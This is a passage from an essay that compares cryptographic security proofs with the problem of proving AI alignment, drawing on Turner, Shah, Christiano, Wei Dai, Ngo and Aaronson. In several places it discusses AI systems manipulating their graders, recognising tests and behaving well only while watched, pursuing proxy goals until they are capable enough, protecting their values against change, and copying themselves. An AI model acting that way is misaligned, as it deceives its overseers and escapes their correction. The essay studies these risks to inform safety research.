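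Turner is fairly sure that nobody will find a grader that withstands this kind of search. He concludes that developers should avoid designs in which one part tries to trick another, and should train systems that value diamonds directly. He argues that such values need not hold up in every situation. In one of his examples, an otherwise kind man becomes abusive whenever he enters a particular holiday home. If the man knows this and starts out somewhere else, he will avoid the house and try to change.

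Turner asks for good rewards only in the situations that a system actually meets during training, and only until it is capable enough to protect its own values. A cryptographic scheme, by contrast, has to withstand even adversaries that nobody will ever run. If developers can meet Turner's requirement, they need a much weaker guarantee than semantic security, but they also have to know when the system has become able to protect its values and whether those values were good by then.

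Critics of Turner's proposal answered that a useful AI system must select very strongly among possible plans, however it thinks. Any proposal therefore has to explain why the system would select for good outcomes and not for something slightly different. According to one critic, an imperfect system with a grader manipulates the grader, while an imperfect system with its own values competes with people for resources to spend on values that don't quite match human ones.

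Strong search can also find flaws when nobody intends harm, as in Soares's example of the circuit that turned into a radio. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* applies this to design, arguing that keeping a system smarter than its designers from becoming adversarial may strain their abilities much as defending against an intelligent attacker would. Pope is right that training has no hostile intent. But when developers train a system until it scores well, they keep whatever produces high scores, which may include behaviour they would have rejected if they had noticed it.

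Shah has pointed out that the two sides agree on more than the security analogy suggests. Both Shah and researchers at MIRI want to avoid creating a hostile system, rather than build one and then defend against it, but they disagree about how carefully developers must work to achieve this. Shah expects capable systems to be unsure what people want. An uncertain system would tend to avoid extreme outcomes, since these usually suit only a few of the goals that people might have. This is a reason to expect weaker pressure on the system's flaws, though it depends on the system remaining uncertain as it learns.

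### Ciphers are designed and networks are learned

Goldwasser and Micali chose squares modulo N partly because the arithmetic made a proof possible. The developers of a neural network choose its general structure, its training data and a measure of success. Training then sets billions of numerical weights, and nobody picks them to make a theorem easier to prove.

Cryptographers can also widen the defender's lead by lengthening the key, which could in theory restore the security that HAWK lost to Claude Mythos Preview. Other engineers use similar margins, often making a beam twice as strong as the expected load requires. A participant in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), an online discussion among researchers, complained that in AI "we do not even know what number we could double". A larger model may be better both at following instructions and at finding loopholes in them.

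In a security proof, cryptographers can assume the ability to run the adversary's program repeatedly on chosen inputs, but in practice they never have access to the attacker. AI developers can run an actual AI system this way and can also read all its weights, although it is difficult to learn anything from the weights.

Aaronson describes a conjecture of Christiano's about networks that turn 2n bits into n numbers. An input is bad if all n numbers are negative. If the weights are random, each number is negative about half the time, so any given input is bad with probability about 1/2ⁿ. There are 2²ⁿ inputs, so around 2ⁿ of them should be bad, or about a thousand out of a million for n = 10. A network with no bad inputs would be a remarkable coincidence unless something about its structure prevented them. Christiano conjectures that whenever a network has no bad inputs, there is some short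 piece of evidence that a program can check efficiently and that distinguishes the network from a random one with, say, 99% confidence.

If he is right, safe behaviour of this kind always leaves evidence that somebody could in principle verify. Aaronson is sceptical. He suspects that a network could avoid every bad input for reasons nobody can identify. He and John Dunbar, a student, have so far established which random networks the question makes sense for. It makes no sense for those whose output hardly depends on the input. For networks that are vastly wider than they are deep, they found that different inputs give unrelated outputs only if the function each artificial neuron applies averages zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU, a very common choice of function, does not, but subtracting a constant from it solves the problem. Trained networks are harder to analyse because they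 have more structure than random ones.

The record of a training run might serve as a secret key. Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center asked whether anything about the model that is easy to compute from the full record can always be worked out from a short digest of it. Aaronson's possible counterexample uses RSA arithmetic. The record is a very long number x, and the model is the remainder when bˣ is divided by N = pq. Anyone who has x can also find the remainder of cˣ for other values of c. If c shares no factor with N, the only digest they need is the remainder when x is divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). For N = 77 = 7 × 11, that divisor is 60, so if x is 1,000,003 the digest is 43. But nobody knows how to compute such a digest for a large N without factoring it. Developers might therefore have to keep the whole record, because they could not tell which small part of it they needed.

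Some researchers think developers could design AI systems so that their alignment can be proved after all. The participant who wanted a number to double gave the example of a program that sorts a list. Ten different numbers can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, but a proof makes it unnecessary to test them all. A list is sorted if no number is greater than the one after it. A program can start with a single number and insert each of the others where it fits, so that the list is sorted after every step. The proof then uses the same idea as the program. This participant expected that once researchers understood what "aligned" meant, a team of experts could build a provably aligned system in a year or two.

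Sorting is easy to specify, since nine comparisons show whether ten numbers are in order. Nobody has a comparable check for alignment. The sorting example is a good answer to the claim that learned systems are too messy for proofs, because developers could choose to build something less messy. But it doesn't show how to specify alignment, and developers would also have to accept any performance lost by using the cleaner design.

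### What tests can show

Cryptographers can recognise a successful attack. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can run the HAWK attack code against a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. Pope thinks this is why breaking systems is such good training for security experts, and why the same lesson doesn't apply to alignment. An alignment researcher who claims to have broken a proposal often can't demonstrate it conclusively.

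A passed test is also hard to interpret. Aaronson expects that any model a reputable company releases will have said during testing that it wants to be helpful and harmless. That answer may reflect how the model will behave, or the model may have recognised that it was being tested. He regards alignment as partly a problem of predicting what a model will do on prompts unlike its training data, and theorists can say very little about that so far.

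In the 2019 discussion, Shah considered two reasons for demanding a proof before building a powerful AI system. He was unsure whether building one without a proof would be irresponsible, given the stakes, and he rejected the claim that it would almost inevitably end in catastrophe. He expected less serious failures with the same underlying causes to come first, so that developers could notice and correct them. He also hoped for tools that would let testers look inside a system and see, for example, if it ever considers whether it could get away with deceiving people. He thought that such tests would remain much easier than proofs. One can often tell from a conversation whether Bob is manipulating Alice, but proving that Bob will never manipulate anybody would be very hard.

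Other participants doubted that the early failures would be informative enough. A system might pursue a decent substitute for what its developers want, and look well aligned until it became capable enough to find cases where the two differ. Shah also cited the wind tunnels and crash tests used in other fields of engineering. His main opponent replied that engineers first design a system they understand, then test it to catch mistakes such as mixed-up units, or effects they overlooked. On this view, a proof is valuable mostly as a sign of understanding, and a developer who cannot come close to proving that a system is safe probably doesn't know enough to interpret its test results either.

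Wei Dai questioned whether a proof could establish that running an AI system will be beneficial. Such a proof would rely on a formal definition of "beneficial", and people can only gain confidence in that definition if many competent researchers look for flaws in it and fail to find any. Researchers could instead look for flaws in the AI design itself and prove narrower statements about it, such as that the system will remain stable when it modifies its own code. The formal definition would be much smaller than the whole design and so easier to inspect, but finding the proof might take a great deal of work and force developers to accept a less competitive system. Wei Dai thought it too early to say which approach was better.

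This argument implies testing definitions the way cryptographers once tested ciphers, by seeing whether anyone can find a flaw. Cryptographers' experience suggests that testing definitions instead of individual ciphers is still worthwhile. Researchers examined one definition of secrecy for decades and used it for thousands of schemes, whereas they had to test each unproven scheme separately. AI safety would get the same benefit only if one definition applied to many systems.

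### Ngo on momentum and fitness

The dispute about proofs comes from a disagreement about whether agency can have an exact theory. In September 2018, Richard Ngo, then a sceptic, named the position he disagreed with "realism about rationality", according to *Something like realism about rationality*. He thought intelligence was more like evolutionary fitness than momentum. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but nobody can write a simple equation for an animal's fitness in terms of its traits, because fitness depends on the whole animal and its environment.

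Demski, who co-wrote "Embedded Agency", accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if rationality is like fitness, researchers should want the equivalent of the theory of evolution, which explains a great deal without an equation for every animal. Ngo still had doubts, because a concept can be useful in ordinary cases but make no sense in the extreme. Biologists can say that one finch is fitter than another on a particular island, but "perfect fitness" has no clear meaning, and he suspected the same of perfect rationality. Demski agreed in part, but replied that some of the work Ngo had in mind was about reasoners with limited computing power, which improve over time and never reach an ideal.

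Ngo now holds a view very close to the one he criticised. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he describes the principles of agency as "scale-free", so that evidence from economics, sociology and politics should help with technical alignment, and vice versa. One thoughtful critic's change of mind is weak evidence about whether the theory exists, but it shows that the question is still open among people who have studied it for years.

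Cryptography has both kinds of concept. Semantic security is like momentum, because its definition is clear even though it covers every efficient adversary. The security of a web server is more like fitness, because it depends on the clock, the error messages and the other software that shares the key. Cryptographers made progress by defining concepts like semantic security exactly and treating the rest as engineering. Researchers who think alignment resembles fitness could still look for a part of it that can be defined exactly on its own.

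### Decades of attacks, and proofs written by AI

Cryptographers took 36 years to get from Goldwasser and Micali's definition to a version of TLS without the vulnerable padding. During that time, anyone could attack the schemes in public, and people could repair them after each failure. Alignment researchers may have less time, and they may not be able to learn from a catastrophic failure.

AI itself could shorten the process. Models now prove hard theorems and find new attacks, including the 2026 results on lattices, which weakens Wei Dai's concern about the effort of finding a proof. One researcher, who has written about the idea with the physicist Max Tegmark, expects AI systems to produce software and hardware with verified safety properties quickly and cheaply. People can already do this, but it takes so much work that they reserve it for high-stakes cases. He would start with the chips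 that AI runs on, so that people could strictly limit how much computing power a system gets and whether it can copy itself. A reader replied that this would usefully supplement alignment but would not verify that an advanced AI system behaves safely.

As proofs become easier to produce, the choice of which statements to prove matters more. Green warns that models are better at producing results that look real than real ones. Computer-checked proofs help with this, but he adds that they remain very sensitive to how the theorem is formulated. Suppose a bank asks for a proof that its AI agent never makes a harmful transfer, and defines a harmful transfer as one to an account on a certain list. If the list is empty, the theorem is true of every agent, and a proof checker will accept the proof.

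Green's examples concern attacks and proofs, so they are not evidence that AI can choose good definitions. A program that is good at mathematics could plausibly help by looking for counterexamples to new definitions, like the one Sloan built for the first definitions of secrecy. It would have more trouble noticing that a definition omits something people care about, because such an omission is not a mathematical error. The definition of signatures, for example, did not cover claims to somebody else's signature.

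A more ambitious plan is to build an AI system that can do expert AI research and have it solve alignment. Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, rejects this plan in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). If it worked, the work might no longer take decades. But researchers would still have to judge whether the system's definition of safety was the right one, and they would be relying on a system that might itself be misaligned.

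### Wei Dai's pessimism and Christiano's answer

Wei Dai thinks the history of cryptography should make people much more pessimistic about alignment. He grants that public-key encryption was a counterintuitive idea that turned out to work after a lot of effort. But researchers needed decades to refine the definition of "security" into something like chosen-ciphertext security, and to find schemes that achieved it. By his account, the first public-key schemes deployed were all broken, though later schemes built on them.

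Cryptographers could define technical concepts fairly easily and run algorithms to test them, yet Koblitz and Menezes found that even published security proofs had often misled people. Wei Dai expects each step to be many times harder in alignment. Researchers might have a method that works but be unable to show that it does, or have an idea close to the right one but be unable to identify the exact version that is safe.

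He worries that an idea of this second kind could be worse than nothing. In cryptography, a scheme that was nearly right gave the next researcher something to repair. But a plausible, unsound theory of alignment could make people feel safe enough to build and deploy more powerful systems and to invest less in other ways of reducing the risk. On this reading, the precedent suggests that the period between the first good idea and the first trustworthy system could be dangerous.

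In 2021 Wei Dai asked Christiano why the comparison had not made him more pessimistic too. Christiano wasn't certain, but he doubted that the failures of proven systems had surprised theorists much. He guessed that for almost any deployed system with a supposed proof of security, a layperson with a background in theory, such as himself, could quickly describe attacks that the proof did not rule out. He had written such proofs himself, and they ruled out large classes of attack without trying to cover every attack. He thought real systems fail mostly because people don't prioritize security.

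Christiano proposed checking this guess by comparing a published security proof for SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers, with a modern implementation. The proof might have no important gap, or it might have one that people already know of, that an interested layperson could find with moderate effort, or that only an expert could find after a long search. He guessed that people already knew of a gap. If they didn't, he thought the likely reason was that nobody had bothered to look, since pointing out a gap without an attack would not be publishable.

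The earlier cases partly support Christiano. The Lucky Thirteen attack broke an assumption that Paterson and colleagues had already stated. But experts relied for years on mistaken proofs for OAEP and OCB2. Christiano said he might become more pessimistic if he worked through cases where people's analyses had gone wrong in subtle and surprising ways, and these two seem to qualify. Both were mathematical errors, which proof checkers can now catch. His account fits better with gaps between a model and the world, which proof checkers can't catch.

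Wei Dai also asked what Christiano would do if researchers could not get convincing proofs. Christiano said he would want a lot of work before anybody used an algorithm where failure would be catastrophic. As one source of evidence among many, researchers would prove whichever important properties they could. They would show how the system might fail if one of their main claims were wrong, give it inputs designed to make it misbehave, and measure how its behaviour changed as it grew. They would also work out which changes to the training process their safety argument allowed, make the ones that seemed most harmful, and test the result.

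This is a reasonable answer to the worry that no single proof can be trusted, but a weaker one to the worry about false confidence. It depends on developers acting on test results and on what theorists tell them, and TLS's designers kept the old padding long after Bleichenbacher's attack.
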